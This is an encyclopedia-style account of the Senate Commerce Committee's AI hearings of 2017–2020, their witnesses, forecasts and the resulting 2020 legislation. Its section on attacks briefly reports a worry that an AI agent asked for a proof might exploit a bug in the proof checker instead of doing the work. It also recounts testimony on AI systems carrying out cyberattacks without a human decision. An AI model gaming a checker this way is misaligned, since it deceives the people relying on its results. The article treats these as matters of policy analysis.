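# US Senate Commerce Committee hearings on artificial intelligence, 2017–2020

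## The committee, its chairs and the hearings

The US Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation (the Commerce Committee) held three main hearings on artificial intelligence (AI) between 2017 and 2020. In December 2017, senators asked about AI as a commercial technology. In June 2019, they examined the algorithms that internet platforms use to hold users' attention. The January 2020 hearing covered "industries of the future", a group including AI in which the first Trump administration wanted the United States to lead. Recurring questions were how capable AI would become and how the country could stay ahead of China and other competitors. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 became law a year after the last hearing.

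The hearings began some years before general-purpose chatbots appeared. *Digital Decision-Making* (2019), the Senate Commerce Committee's official transcript of the first hearing, opens with a statement by Roger Wicker, a Mississippi Republican. His examples of everyday AI were phone maps that suggest a faster route, search engines that learn from past queries, news suggestions and advertisements on social media, and semi-autonomous vehicles.

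### What the committee does

The Senate Commerce Committee calls its jurisdiction "vast" on its website and lists 22 subjects, including highways, fisheries, insurance, communications, consumer issues and technology. The list was nearly the same in January 2017, when the committee divided its work among six subcommittees, each with its own chair.

AI is not on the list, but it touches the list in several places. Internet platforms come in through communications, and self-driving cars through transport. Thune (2018), a piece about Facebook's handling of personal data by the South Dakota Republican John Thune, who was then chairman, adds that the committee has jurisdiction over federal consumer protection. It also oversees much of the government's civilian science. AIP's *Senate Commerce, Science, and Transportation Committee*, a profile from the American Institute of Physics, lists these bodies:

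- the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for basic research
- the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which works on measurement and technical standards
- the space agency NASA
- the oceans and weather agency NOAA
- the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy

No single subcommittee owned AI, which is why the hearings on it are scattered across the committee's records.

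Committees do not make decisions at hearings. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), invited witnesses speak briefly, submit a longer written statement and then answer questions from each senator in turn. Wicker and Thune both asked their witnesses to keep their opening remarks to about five minutes.

A committee does its formal work on a bill at a markup, where members propose amendments, vote on them, and finally vote on whether to send the bill to the full Senate. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Committee Markup Process in the Senate* (2024), a third of the members must attend for the committee to do any business, and a majority must be physically present for the final vote. The committee can only recommend changes to a bill that the Senate has referred to it, and the Senate must adopt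 them for the bill to change.

The chair largely decides which bills and topics get either kind of meeting. A bill can advance without any hearing, according to a Congressional Research Service guide, so the fact that AI hearings preceded an AI law is weak evidence that they led to it. The guide describes a more modest use for hearings, drawing the attention of colleagues, the public and the press to a proposal.

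### Who chaired what

Republicans held the Senate majority throughout these years, so they chaired every committee. The leading member of the minority party on a committee or subcommittee is called the ranking member. Wicker and Thune swapped posts halfway through the period, so hearings are easy to misattribute.

In the 2017–2018 Congress, Thune chaired the full committee, with Bill Nelson of Florida as ranking member, and Wicker chaired the Subcommittee on Communications, Technology, Innovation, and the Internet. By the June 2019 hearing, transcribed in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Optimizing for Engagement* (2024), Wicker chaired the full committee, with Maria Cantwell of Washington as ranking member, and Thune chaired the communications subcommittee. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, was the subcommittee's ranking member under both Wicker and Thune.

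The communications subcommittee included nearly every member of the full committee. In December 2017 it had 25 of the 27 members, everyone except Thune and Nelson, and in 2019 it had 24 of 26, everyone except Wicker and Cantwell. Twenty senators attended its 2017 hearing and 14 attended its 2019 hearing, compared with 14 at the full committee's session in January 2020.

### The hearing of November 2016

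The committee had already met on AI once. On 30 November 2016 Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who now chairs the full committee, chaired a hearing of the Subcommittee on Space, Science, and Competitiveness titled "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence". His office, in *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*, called it the first hearing in Congress "focused solely on artificial intelligence", which does not rule out earlier hearings that covered AI among other subjects. The Computing Research Association's *Senate Committee Examines the "Dawn of Artificial Intelligence"* (2016) reports only that Cruz thought it was the first.

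Cruz's witnesses in 2016 were Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Andrew Moore of Carnegie Mellon University, Steve Chien of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and Andrew Futreal, who worked on genomic medicine at a Texas cancer centre. OpenAI is now one of the leading AI developers, but nobody from the company testified at the three main hearings that followed. Cruz warned that ceding leadership in AI to China or Russia would put the United States at a technological disadvantage and could affect national security, a theme that returned in the later hearings.

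### The three main hearings

The details below come from the two transcripts already named and from the Senate Commerce Committee's *Industries of the Future* (2023).

| Hearing and date | Panel and presiding senator | Witnesses | Year of printed transcript |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Digital Decision-Making: The Building Blocks of Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence", 12 December 2017 | Communications subcommittee, Roger Wicker | Cindy Bethel, Mississippi State University; Daniel Castro, Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (a think tank); Victoria Espinel, BSA The Software Alliance (a trade group); Dario Gil, IBM; Edward Felten, Princeton University | 2019 |
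| "Optimizing for Engagement: Understanding the Use of Persuasive Technology on Internet Platforms", 25 June 2019 | Communications subcommittee, John Thune | Tristan Harris, Center for Humane Technology; Maggie Stanphill, Google; Stephen Wolfram, Wolfram Research (a software company); Rashida Richardson, AI Now Institute, New York University | 2024 |
| "Industries of the Future", 15 January 2020 | Full committee, Roger Wicker | Michael Kratsios, US Chief Technology Officer, White House science office; Walter Copan, director of NIST; France Córdova, director of NSF; Michael O'Rielly and Jessica Rosenworcel, Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | 2023 |

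Only the first of these hearings was entirely about AI. Wicker convened it to examine commercial uses of AI and machine learning, and what he called responsible design and deployment. Two of the five witnesses were computer scientists, and the other three came from a company, a trade group and a pro-innovation think tank. None of the five worked for the federal government. In his opening statement, Schatz complained that the government had no AI policy and announced a bill for an independent commission.

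Thune's 2019 hearing focused more narrowly on persuasive technology, a use of AI in which design and algorithms aim to change what users do. He said he had called the hearing partly to inform a bill he was drafting, which would let people use a platform without algorithms using their personal data to shape what they see. He also wanted to know whether Congress should consider requiring "algorithmic explanation and transparency". Google was the only large platform company to testify.

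The January 2020 hearing covered AI alongside quantum information science, advanced manufacturing and 5G. All five witnesses were federal officials from bodies within the committee's remit. Kratsios, who was there to speak for the administration's policy, described American leadership in these industries as "an administration priority since inauguration". The transcript is good evidence of what the administration wanted but weaker evidence of whether the policy was working, since no outside researcher or company was present to dispute the account.

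### Other sessions that touched on AI

AI also came up between 2017 and 2019 at hearings on other subjects:

- **22 March 2017.** The full committee under Thune discussed new technologies and computer security. AI came first among the technologies in the announcement, the Senate Commerce Committee's *The Promises and Perils of Emerging Technologies for Cybersecurity* (2017), ahead of blockchain and quantum computing.
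- **14 June 2017.** Thune's full committee took up obstacles to testing and selling self-driving cars. Witnesses in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Paving the Way for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2017) included an executive from the chipmaker NVIDIA.
- **September 2017.** The committee held a hearing on automated trucks a week after it had put out draft legislation on automated vehicles. Transportation for America's *Federal approach to regulating automated vehicles described as a "giveaway"* (2017), an advocacy group's hostile account, objected that the draft left too much oversight to manufacturers.
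- **10 April 2018.** Thune and Chuck Grassley, chairman of the Judiciary Committee, jointly questioned Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. The subject of the Senate Commerce Committee's *Facebook, Social Media Privacy, and the Use and Abuse of Data* (2018) was privacy, after the firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained information on 87 million users.
- **22 October 2019.** Cory Gardner, a Colorado Republican, led a session on research funding and competition with China. The announcement, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Research and Innovation* (2019), carries the label "Full Committee Hearing", but it was a meeting of his nine-member science subcommittee.

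The two sessions on vehicles have the strongest claim to be AI hearings, since a self-driving car depends on AI to perceive the road and respond to it. The October 2019 session has a weak claim, because AI comes up in the opening statements only in passing, when Wicker mentions professors and students in Mississippi who used it to test driverless cars off-road (transcript: Senate Commerce Committee, *Research and Innovation*, 2023). The session is included here mainly because Gardner and Tammy Baldwin of Wisconsin, the subcommittee's ranking member, made the argument about China and federal research money that the full committee heard again three months later.

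Witnesses' home states probably had some influence on their selection. Three of the four at that session came from universities in Mississippi, Wisconsin and Arizona, and each was welcomed or introduced by a senator from that state. Bethel, a witness in 2017, taught at a university in Wicker's state.

### The transcripts

The official transcripts came out late, and the delays grew. The Government Publishing Office printed the one for Cruz's hearing, the Senate Commerce Committee's *The dawn of artificial intelligence* (2017), within about a year. The transcript of the December 2017 hearing came out in 2019. Those of the next two main hearings appeared out of order, the January 2020 one in 2023 and the June 2019 one in 2024, by which time the 2020 Act had been law for years. The delays probably did little practical harm, because the committee posts written testimony and video on its website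 at the time of a hearing. But dating testimony by the year on the transcript's title page can place it years too late.

The Senate Commerce Committee's printed version contains errors despite the long wait. Thune refers to the "filter level" that social media create, where he almost certainly said "filter bubble", and Harris talks about "infinitely strolling feeds".

The printed volumes add material not spoken at the hearings: prepared statements, letters from outside groups, and witnesses' later answers to senators' written questions. Much of the careful wording, including most of the definitions that follow, is in the prepared statements.

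### Machine learning, narrow AI and general AI

Participants in 2017 did not share one definition of AI. Bethel noted in a written statement to the Senate Commerce Committee that researchers often disagree about what counts. Wicker described it as technology "capable of taking on human-like intelligence". Castro called it a field of computer science that tries to build systems that do tasks much as a person would, especially those involving learning and making decisions.

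They agreed more closely on machine learning. Castro defined it as a branch of AI whose algorithms use data to work out solutions that nobody has spelled out for them in code. Programmers had previously had to write each function by hand, he explained. Google's translation software learned from translated documents it found online.

Gil said that Arthur Samuel, an IBM scientist, coined the term "machine learning" in 1959. As an example, he described an algorithm that analyses a large number of pictures people have labelled "car" or "no car" and can then pick out cars in new pictures. He explained that much of the recent progress came from artificial neural networks, which are layers of simple connected processing units loosely modelled on the brain. Very complex networks of this kind are called deep learning. The idea was decades old, but for most of that time researchers had lacked the digital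 data and computing power to use it in practice.

Castro and Felten both distinguished narrow AI from a broader kind. Castro defined narrow AI as systems "adept at performing specific tasks, but only those specific types of tasks". Apple's voice assistant Siri can interpret a spoken command, but the algorithms behind it cannot drive a car or read medical records. Felten's definition was slightly broader, allowing a narrow system to serve "one application or a narrow range of applications".

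Felten called the broader kind general AI. His written statement defined it as "a single, all-purpose artificial brain that could address any cognitive challenge", as adaptable as human intelligence. In his spoken testimony, he added that it was the sort of thing "we see in the movies". Castro called it strong AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), and described it as a hypothetical system that could match or exceed human intelligence and apply it to any problem. He blamed many of the public's fears on people who confused AGI with narrow AI.

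Felten and Castro gave clear examples of narrow systems, but neither definition included a test senators could use to tell whether a later system was still narrow. This gap may not have seemed urgent in 2017, because both men thought Congress had to deal only with narrow AI for the time being.

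## How capable witnesses expected AI to become

At the December 2017 hearing, every witness who discussed general AI said it was far in the future, and Felten and Gil told senators to make policy without taking it into account. Their advice assumed that AI would remain a set of separate tools, an assumption that held for only a few years.

### The case for leaving general AI out

Felten made the argument most fully in his written testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee. It has three steps:

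1. AI is "different solutions for different tasks". Most progress had come from fitting techniques to one application, and each new application took expert developers significant effort.
2. Nobody had a clear technical path to general AI.
3. So policy should concentrate on narrow AI "for at least the next decade", which runs to the end of 2027.

Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, asked Gil in writing how IBM would stop a system that kept learning after its release from developing unacceptable behaviour. Gil replied that factory robots, digital assistants and medical decision aids each did one narrow task and could not learn even a similar one on their own, which was a fair description of the products then on sale. He added that researchers were working on systems that could learn similar tasks on their own.

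The third step of Felten's argument does not really follow from the second. If nobody knows how to build something, it is hard to say how long it will take, and ten years is a long time in a field that had, by Felten's own account, just gone through an "unexpected acceleration". A better reason for his conclusion, which doesn't depend on a date, is that senators have limited time and it is hard to write sensible rules for a machine that nobody can yet describe. Felten came close to saying this when he told the hearing that "narrow AI is what we have".

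### James Bond and Skynet

Senator Jerry Moran, a Kansas Republican, asked whether general AI was science fiction, more like a James Bond film than the present day. Felten said that for now it was. He thought general AI was not close, but he could not rule it out "far in the future" and thought policymakers should stay alert to it.

When Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, asked which claims about AI and jobs were alarmist, Gil said that people often had general AI in mind, which was "decades away at best". Castro was more dismissive, writing in his statement that systems that could fully mimic the human brain would exist only in Hollywood scripts for the foreseeable future.

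Cruz pressed hardest, quoting the physicist Stephen Hawking, who had warned that AI could redesign itself ever faster and leave humans behind, and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, who had called AI "summoning the demon". Cruz then asked when Skynet, the computer network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, would go online. "Hopefully never," Felten said, and Cruz told him that was the right answer. Without citing a survey, Felten added that experts disagreed about how likely such scenarios were, but that virtually all of them thought the scenarios were far off, and that the people most involved in AI research tended to be the most sceptical.

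Gil agreed with Felten. He told Cruz that practitioners would all say "20-plus years", and that when scientists say that, it is code for "we just don't know". This answer was more candid than the "decades away at best" he had offered Young earlier in the same session, and it gives much less support to a ten-year plan. Gil still thought it would be a mistake to base policy on a hypothetical that nobody had a credible path to.

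No one on the panel argued for a shorter timescale, and OpenAI, which was trying to build general AI, was absent.

### General-purpose models by 2026

The first step of Felten's argument proved wrong as a forecast. Developers found that a model trained on enormous amounts of text could draft a letter, write a program or work on a mathematical problem without anyone building a separate system for each. Felten had noted that more data and engineering usually improve an AI system, but he expected the gains to come one task at a time.

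The most striking result so far is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, found the proof while working with the company's model, Claude, and released it on 20 November 2026. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, two separate tools had confirmed that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independent checkers had accepted the proof. Claude had failed at the same problem earlier in the year, though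 Anthropic reported that the attempt produced a different new result.

It is less clear how much credit the machine deserves. Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) credits AI, while Williams's title credits the mathematician. Breitner, who programmed one of the checkers, calls the proof "AI-written" in *Riemann con leche* (2026). Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026) summarises a Quanta Magazine report that Alpöge had guided Claude repeatedly over several months. By contrast, most of the 377 results that OpenAI released in October 2026 came from a single prompt.

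A general-purpose model proved the theorem, which conflicts with what witnesses expected in 2017. Felten would have expected the proof to come from a system that experts had built for number theory. Proving a famous theorem does not by itself show that a system is general, since chess programs beat every human player and are still narrow.

Read literally, Felten's definition of general AI probably still excludes such models, though this is open to dispute. One model now does the work of many of the separate tools he described, but he also required a system that could take on *any* cognitive challenge as flexibly as a person. A model would fail that test if people remained clearly better at even one kind of thinking. Alpöge's months of guidance also suggest that Claude could not yet have carried out the whole project alone.

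This does little to justify the advice. Congress needed to think about systems general enough to use for almost anything, and those arrived before Felten's decade ended, whatever one calls them. Gil's "decades" is harder to judge because his 20 years run until at least 2037 on the strict definition, but it now looks too long. Castro's remark about Hollywood may stay true indefinitely without mattering much, since a machine can match people at a task without mimicking the brain.

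Felten correctly predicted that machines would overtake people on different tasks at different times, rather than all at once. He also called successful AI "an alien intelligence" that might handle very complex problems, fail at easy ones and be hard for its human teammates to understand. The Riemann proof fits that description well. Torres notes that Alpöge published no ordinary paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Quanta's reporter expected mathematicians to accept the result before anyone understood it.

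### Whether the same policies serve both

Felten also told Cruz that the risks AI already posed were "baby versions" of the ones a general AI would bring, so the policies that made sense now were also the way to "warm up" for later. If he was right, misjudging when general AI would arrive would do little harm.

Some of this still holds even though the first premise was wrong. In his written testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee, Felten suggested borrowing from safety engineering. Developers would state which safety and fairness properties a system had and under what operating conditions, then support the claim with design reviews, laboratory tests and monitoring during use. It makes sense to ask for such evidence for a general system too, but listing the operating conditions is much harder. Engineers can specify when a system that reads X-rays should work, but users of a general-purpose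 model keep finding new uses for it.

Hawking's worry about a machine that redesigns itself fits the argument less well, because none of the products Gil described was an early version of such a machine. They could not learn even a closely related task. Gil did mention a safeguard that might apply: limits on behaviour that only humans could change and that would override whatever a system learned after its release. But in the same answer he quoted an IBM principle that such systems "will not realistically attain consciousness or independent agency". A regulator who accepted that principle would have had little reason to prepare for systems that did attain them.

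The argument also holds only if governments act on the small risks. Felten saw no need for special AI regulation, so this early action would mostly have been research, technical standards and adjustments to existing rules.

### Jobs and the 47% figure

Much of the discussion of jobs was about one number. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, two Oxford academics, published *The Future of Employment*. Castro summarised it as a prediction that 47% of US jobs could disappear over 20 years. He called the prediction misleading and gave the Senate Commerce Committee three reasons:

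- The total included occupations that machines were unlikely to take over, such as fashion models and barbers. Someone in Japan had once tried sending a robot down a runway, he told senators, and nobody had done it since.
- The productivity growth it implied was only slightly higher than in the mid-1990s, when the United States was creating plenty of jobs.
- It treated the amount of work as fixed. In practice, higher productivity leads to higher wages or lower prices, people spend the difference, and the spending creates other jobs.

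The objections vary in strength. Fashion models and barbers make up a tiny share of employment, so removing them would barely change the figure, although their presence casts doubt on the method. The point about the 1990s is more convincing. The last objection is standard economics, but it concerns the total number of jobs. Nearly half of existing jobs could disappear even if new ones replaced them all, which would still be a very large disruption. Castro accepted that some workers would lose their jobs and wanted stronger safety nets, reformed unemployment insurance and more retraining.

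He was also less strict with forecasts he liked. In the same statement, he repeated without criticism a McKinsey estimate that automating knowledge work with AI would generate $5.2 trillion to $6.7 trillion in economic value by 2025.

In his rebuttal, Gil described jobs as bundles of tasks. He expected AI to take over some tasks and reorganise others, but he thought few occupations would vanish and workers would earn more for whatever machines could not do. He also expected new roles, including "trainers" who teach AI systems and "explainers" who work out how a system reached its decision. His case depends on AI staying narrow. If one system can learn most tasks, including those in the new roles, employers may have much less work left to pay a premium for. Gil more or less acknowledged this when he told Young that alarm about the labour market came from picturing general AI.

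Peters thought that enthusiasts played down the employment problem and frightened people exaggerated it. He was more worried about wages. He argued that industries were already concentrating in fewer companies, which had held down pay and discouraged new businesses, and that AI could speed this up. Castro answered that occupations were changing more slowly than at any time in 165 years. Peters replied that low turnover was a sign of a less dynamic economy, and that many economists considered this a big reason for growing inequality.

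Espinel hoped that small businesses would also get access to AI, but Peters replied that AI took a lot of capital and that a family shop could not have a system like Amazon's. Felten gave Peters some support, writing after the hearing that AI might have "a natural tendency toward concentration" because large companies were more likely to hold the large datasets it often needs.

The 47% figure remained in use after the rebuttals. Cantwell, the next senator to speak after Castro attacked it in 2017, used it in her opening statement to the Senate Commerce Committee in January 2020. She said that about 47% of jobs "could be at risk of automation", and that not all of that was due to AI. She also cited a 2016 White House study predicting that AI would create some jobs. Her wording was more careful than Castro's and closer to the original paper, whose subtitle asks how *susceptible* jobs are to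 computerisation.

If the forecast meant that nearly half of US jobs would be gone by "2025 or 2030", as Castro put it from memory at the hearing, it had plainly failed by 2025. If it was an estimate of how many jobs machines could eventually do, it is still open, and the 20 years in Castro's written version do not end until 2033. The arrival of general-purpose models makes it harder to dismiss than it was in 2017. Gil's forecast is unsettled for the same reason, because he relied on a limit to what machines could do that has since moved a long way.

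### Attacks with no human deciding

Cantwell wanted the government to use AI to find errors in code before attackers did. Felten said this was "rapidly becoming a necessity" because attackers were adopting the same tools. Gil expected a contest of "AI against AI".

Wicker then asked whether a hostile force could empower an AI system to go ahead with a cyberattack without a human making the final decision. Gil said it was possible. When Wicker asked how close it was, Gil gave no date but explained why such an attack would be hard to stop. Defenders can work out the fixed rules of an ordinary attack program, but a program based on machine learning could change its methods according to what it found, so the defence would have to adapt as well.

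Felten thought this was not fundamentally new. Computer viruses already spread from machine to machine and did damage without further instructions, and AI would make them more sophisticated and adaptive. Espinel doubted that "decision" was the right word. She thought the AI made a recommendation, and a person who had set the system to act on it automatically had made the decision in advance.

Felten's comparison explains the mechanics well, and Espinel's point is useful for assigning blame. But both of them, like Gil, described a person who wanted an attack, as Wicker had in his question. None of the three considered a system that breaks through security to achieve some other goal its user had set.

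The part about finding flaws came true. Breitner writes that by 2026 AI models had become "really good at finding bugs", including in the software that checks mathematical proofs. This led some people in his field to wonder whether an AI agent told to produce a proof might exploit a bug in the checker instead of doing the work, a worry the 2017 panel did not discuss. Breitner considers this theoretical for Lean, where he has seen no agent try it without being asked. But Espinel's account would not cover such a case, because the person decided in advance only to ask for a proof.

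## Competitiveness, standards and the National AI Initiative

Everyone who raised the subject in December 2017 wanted the United States to stay ahead in AI, and Castro and Felten both thought it was ahead already. Castro's complaint was that the government had no strategy for staying there. He told the Senate Commerce Committee that it had not even declared an intent to lead, and listed four countries that had:

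- **Canada** had launched a strategy in March 2017 to train more AI researchers and set up three major research centres.
- **China** had published a plan in July 2017 to match the leading countries by 2020 and become the world's "premier artificial intelligence innovation center" by 2030. It also intended to make high school students take AI classes.
- **Japan** had a roadmap, published in May 2017, for research on productivity, mobility and health.
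- **Britain** had just produced a budget that paid for 450 PhD researchers and a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation.

This was a little unfair to the federal government, because the Obama administration had published a strategic plan for AI research in October 2016, which Castro wanted Congress to fund. But the country had no plan for getting businesses to use AI, which he cared about most. He thought American firms would win or lose against foreign competitors depending on how quickly they adopted the technology.

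As evidence that the lead was slipping, he noted that China had passed the United States by 2014 in the number of papers published and cited in fields such as deep learning. This shows a large Chinese research effort but is weak evidence about adoption.

Felten considered the lead of American companies fairly safe in the short run, but the country's lead in research less so. He wrote that federal funding had been roughly flat while companies were hiring away the academics who trained the next generation. Companies did plenty of their own research, but he did not expect them to cover basic science or subjects such as safety and accountability. If Felten was right, research grants and visas for foreign experts would help most, whereas Castro's argument favoured removing obstacles for business.

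Schatz called the competitiveness side of AI "relatively straightforward morally". But he told Castro that the aim could not simply be to race as fast as possible in every sector, because defence, criminal justice and policing were much harder cases than agriculture.

### Requests and bills in 2017

Three of the witnesses, Castro, Espinel and Felten, wanted more federal research money, especially for work that companies were unlikely to fund. Felten told Moran that private investment in AI research was already much larger than the government's. All four of the witnesses from outside Mississippi also wanted more people with the right skills. Espinel cited a federal forecast of 1.4 million computing jobs by 2020, against 400,000 computer science students able to fill them.

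On data, Espinel favored the OPEN Government Data Act, a bill sponsored by Schatz that would make federal agencies publish non-sensitive data in usable form. It became law in January 2019 as part of a broader act on evidence in policymaking. Castro also wanted the Census Bureau to measure how many businesses used AI, much as the government had once tracked rural electrification.

Castro asked for better planning of research across agencies, and Felten suggested that an existing White House subcommittee on machine learning could be the focal point. He also suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) could set technical standards, document best practices with industry and bring interested groups together, as it had done for computer security.

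Cantwell, Young and Edward Markey of Massachusetts had written a bill to create a federal advisory committee on AI. Young told the Senate Commerce Committee that the advisory committee would help Congress understand the policy issues, and he invited the witnesses to suggest topics. Schatz proposed an independent commission with a larger role. He wanted it to coordinate the 16 or more agencies whose work touched AI and to take on ethical questions, such as the use of software that infers a job applicant's religion or race from social media when an employer may not legally ask about either.

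Neither proposal became law in that form. Both also predated the testimony, since the senators arrived at the hearing with their plans already made.

### The American AI Initiative

The administration had an answer to Castro's complaint by January 2020, when Kratsios described the American AI Initiative to the Senate Commerce Committee as "our Nation's AI strategy". President Trump had launched the initiative by executive order in February 2019. Kratsios grouped the administration's work on AI and the other industries of the future under four pillars: basic research, workforce training, light-touch regulation and international engagement. Light-touch regulation meant relying on existing law and adding rules only for specific harms.

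Under the initiative, agencies were to give AI priority in their research budgets, fellowships and training grants, and to open more federal data to researchers. The president's budget request for fiscal 2020 included nearly $1 billion for non-defence AI research. The government published a breakdown of that spending by agency for the first time.

The new funding total is hard to compare with earlier figures. Castro had put federal AI research at about $1.1 billion in 2015, which would suggest no growth, but he did not say that his figure left out defence. The new breakdown was probably more useful than either total because it gave Congress a baseline.

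Kratsios also gave the initiative rather generous credit, since it gathered existing efforts under one name. His examples of important investments included a $2 billion programme dating from September 2018 at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The Pentagon's Joint AI Center and the White House's Select Committee on AI, which coordinated research across agencies, were older still.

On 13 January 2020, two days before the hearing, the White House asked for public comments on draft guidance telling agencies how to approach regulating AI in the private sector. Agencies would have to consider ways to reduce barriers to AI before regulating it. They would also have to consider fairness, transparency, safety and security, and they could treat different industries differently. Kratsios told the hearing that the principles in the guidance were the first of their kind in the world, but in a later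 written answer to the committee he said the United States was "among the first".

Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, questioned how the approach applied to self-driving cars. He was disappointed that new federal guidance only encouraged manufacturers to submit extra safety information. Kratsios confirmed that submission was voluntary and, when asked whether it should be compulsory, left the decision to the department's own policy process.

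Besides making an economic case for leadership, Kratsios told Cruz that adversaries were using AI to track people and "surveil minorities", and that the technology would reflect those adversaries' values if the West fell behind. The United States and other members of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, had agreed on principles for trustworthy AI in May 2019.

Castro had similarly argued two years earlier that American leadership would keep safety and ethics embedded in AI. Both men assumed that American developers would build in the right values if they stayed ahead. That assumption is at best incomplete, since a company in a close race also has a reason to spend less time on safety.

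### What senators asked in January 2020

The Senate Commerce Committee's *Committee Announces Hearing on Industries of the Future* listed AI first among the technologies, but most of the questions at the hearing were about other subjects. Ten senators spoke in a session of just under two hours. Only Cantwell spent most of her turn on AI, while Young and Cruz spent about half of theirs on it. The rest of the session was largely about 5G, the radio spectrum it needs, manufacturing and training, with digressions on robocalls, genetically modified wheat and Wi-Fi on school buses.

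The presence of two FCC commissioners partly explains this. Rosenworcel told the Senate Commerce Committee that the United States had concentrated on high-band spectrum, which carries a lot of data but only over short distances, so it suits cities. At least 16 other countries had already auctioned mid-band spectrum, which reaches further. O'Rielly denied that the United States was behind, but agreed that it was in a race. Senators could argue about which frequencies to auction and how soon, but they had no similarly concrete decision to argue about on AI.

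Cantwell was concerned about deepfakes, realistic fake images and videos made with AI. Researchers at the University of Washington had told her that people could still detect them, but that AI might improve them until nobody could. She feared that a false video could set off an international incident, and asked how the United States could lead in addressing the problem.

The three science officials answered mainly by citing research programmes. Copan mentioned NIST reports on attacks against machine learning, and Córdova described NSF grants on misinformation and bias. Kratsios said that lawmakers would be hamstrung without technology to identify fakes. Cantwell suggested that the problem needed "some leadership" and asked Copan whether he worried that such an incident was already possible. He did not answer her question, but said that policy needed good data and measurement.

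Young thought China had an advantage because it could take its citizens' private information and train AI on it. He asked how the United States could make better use of the data it had. Kratsios said the White House budget office was looking for valuable federal datasets to release. He also mentioned homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on data while it stays encrypted, which could let researchers learn from sensitive records without seeing them. He said health data had the highest value and the highest risk.

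### NIST and technical standards

In his opening statement, Wicker asked the witnesses to discuss global standards that would make AI systems "reliable, safe, fair, and accurate". A technical standard is an agreed definition, test or procedure. Companies usually adopt standards voluntarily, but customers can write them into contracts and regulators can refer to them in rules. A country whose experts help draft international standards can therefore influence products in other countries.

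Copan could point to a plan for government participation in setting AI standards, which NIST had published in August 2019 as directed by that year's executive order. The plan identified nine areas for standards and called for "deeper, consistent, long-term engagement". Twelve NIST experts already sat on the main international committee for AI standards. In October 2019 the government appointed a NIST employee to coordinate standards work across agencies.

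Much of NIST's own work was at an earlier stage, working out how to measure the qualities that Wicker had listed. In December 2019 it had reported on how accurately face recognition software identified people of different sexes, ages and racial backgrounds. It was also preparing draft principles for AI systems that can explain their decisions, and planning a testbed to look for weaknesses. The sums were small; Moran, who chaired the subcommittee that funded NIST, had secured an extra $8 million for its AI work in fiscal 2020.

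Roy Blunt, a Missouri Republican, asked in a written question whether NIST would develop a voluntary framework for trustworthy AI, like its cybersecurity framework. Copan replied that this "may be premature". He wrote that the cybersecurity framework had succeeded because the technology was mature and many people understood it, whereas AI was at an early stage. He said NIST would develop measurement tools first and hold workshops on managing the risks of AI.

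NIST's position was reasonable for a measurement agency, since a framework without tests can become a list of good intentions. But waiting for AI to mature also had a drawback, because companies were already selling it. Within a year, Congress ordered NIST to write the framework.

### The Industries of the Future Act

Wicker used the hearing to promote the Industries of the Future Act, which he had introduced that week with Gardner, Baldwin and Peters. The bill would direct the administration to draw up a plan to double the government's baseline spending on these industries by 2022 and raise civilian spending on them to $10 billion by 2025.

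The second target covered all the industries together, so it did not imply a tenfold increase on the nearly $1 billion requested for AI. Doubling that request would have brought AI funding to about $2 billion by 2022. Córdova said NSF alone had spent $500 million on AI in the previous year.

The bill required only that the administration send Congress a plan. It provided no money, so the spending would still have depended on later budgets. Kratsios welcomed the bill and said he looked forward to working with Congress on more research funding, but he did not commit the administration to either number.

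Peters pointed out that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, had tried in 2017 to total the government's spending on manufacturing but could not, because 58 programmes were spread across 11 agencies. A doubling is hard to verify if the baseline is unknown. When the witnesses described how well their agencies worked together, Peters asked them to "tell me what we can do better, not what we are doing great".

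### The route to the 2020 Act

The National Quantum Initiative Act of December 2018 gave Congress a model for an AI law. It created a coordination office in the White House, authorised research money and called for new research centres. Kratsios told the Senate Commerce Committee that the act "originated in this committee". Thune had introduced a Senate version, but the bill that became law, H.R. 6227, came from the House.

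The quantum act also showed the delay between authorisation, which permits a programme and recommends a funding level, and appropriation, which provides the money. Kratsios reported that the appropriations law of December 2019, a year after the act, included funding for the research centres.

The AI law followed a similar course:

1. **May 2019.** Martin Heinrich, Rob Portman and Schatz introduced the Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act in the Senate. It proposed a national coordination office and $2.2 billion over five years. Only Schatz sat on the Commerce Committee.
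2. **March 2020.** Eddie Bernice Johnson and Frank Lucas, the senior Democrat and Republican on the House Science Committee, introduced H.R. 6216, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act.
3. **July 2020.** The House added the text of H.R. 6216 to its annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress passes every year and which often carries unrelated measures.
4. **December 2020.** The AI provisions stayed in the final defence bill for fiscal 2021. So did a version of the Industries of the Future Act. Trump vetoed the bill for reasons unconnected with AI.
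5. **1 January 2021.** The Senate completed the override of his veto, and the bill became law.

The Act authorised roughly $6 billion over the five years to fiscal 2025, most of it for NSF. The table compares the Act's main parts with what people had asked for at the hearings and what the government was already doing.

| Part of the Act | Closest request at the hearings | Already under way by January 2020 | What followed |
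| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National AI Initiative Office, in the White House science office | Castro and Felten: better coordination. Schatz: a coordinating commission | Select Committee on AI, from May 2018 | Office opened in January 2021 |
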